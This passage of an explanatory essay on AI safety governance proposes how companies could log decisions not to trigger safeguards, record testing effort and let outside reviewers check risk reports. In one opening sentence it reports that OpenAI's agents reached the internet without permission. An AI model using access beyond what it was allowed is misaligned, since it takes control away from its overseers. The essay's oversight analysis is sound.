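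A quiet period can also make a bad decision look harmless. OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet without permission from late May, but Hugging Face suffered no intrusion until July. The failure to stop the tests was already a mistake in June, because staff had seen behaviour that should have been reported to someone with the power to act.

### What a full list would need

Companies could also record decisions not to trigger safeguards in the kind of log already described for triggers. Each model's entry should start before release, when staff first give the model tools or test it with reduced safeguards, because that is when OpenAI's research model became dangerous. This is already partly practical, since Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has sections on unreleased models and on reviewing models before internal use.

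The list should also include dangers for which the company has no threshold, and explain why. The entry for persuasion would record that OpenAI removed it in April 2025 and give a review date, when the company would have to reconsider in light of new studies. Anthropic would still have had an entry for cyber operations after version 3.0 of its policy dropped them.

Each finding should include a note on how hard the testers tried, because weak testing can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting a model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low, but a reviewer would need to see which findings were affected before agreeing. The note should also say when a company cleared a model by comparing it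 with another, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 5, so that reviewers who discover an error in one finding can check the others that relied on it.

Reviewers should check weaker models as well as the strongest ones. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes misuse, from cyberattacks to fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In all but one case, the misuse involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the stronger Fable or Mythos models. These are only the cases that Anthropic detected, but they suggest that a company can't treat a model as harmless just because it has a stronger one.

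Companies could not publish all of this safely, so someone outside would have to see the full list. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. A reviewer would also need a way to find models missing from the list, such as comparing it with the company's records of large training runs and internal tests. Those records would have shown that OpenAI's research model existed even if nobody had rated it.
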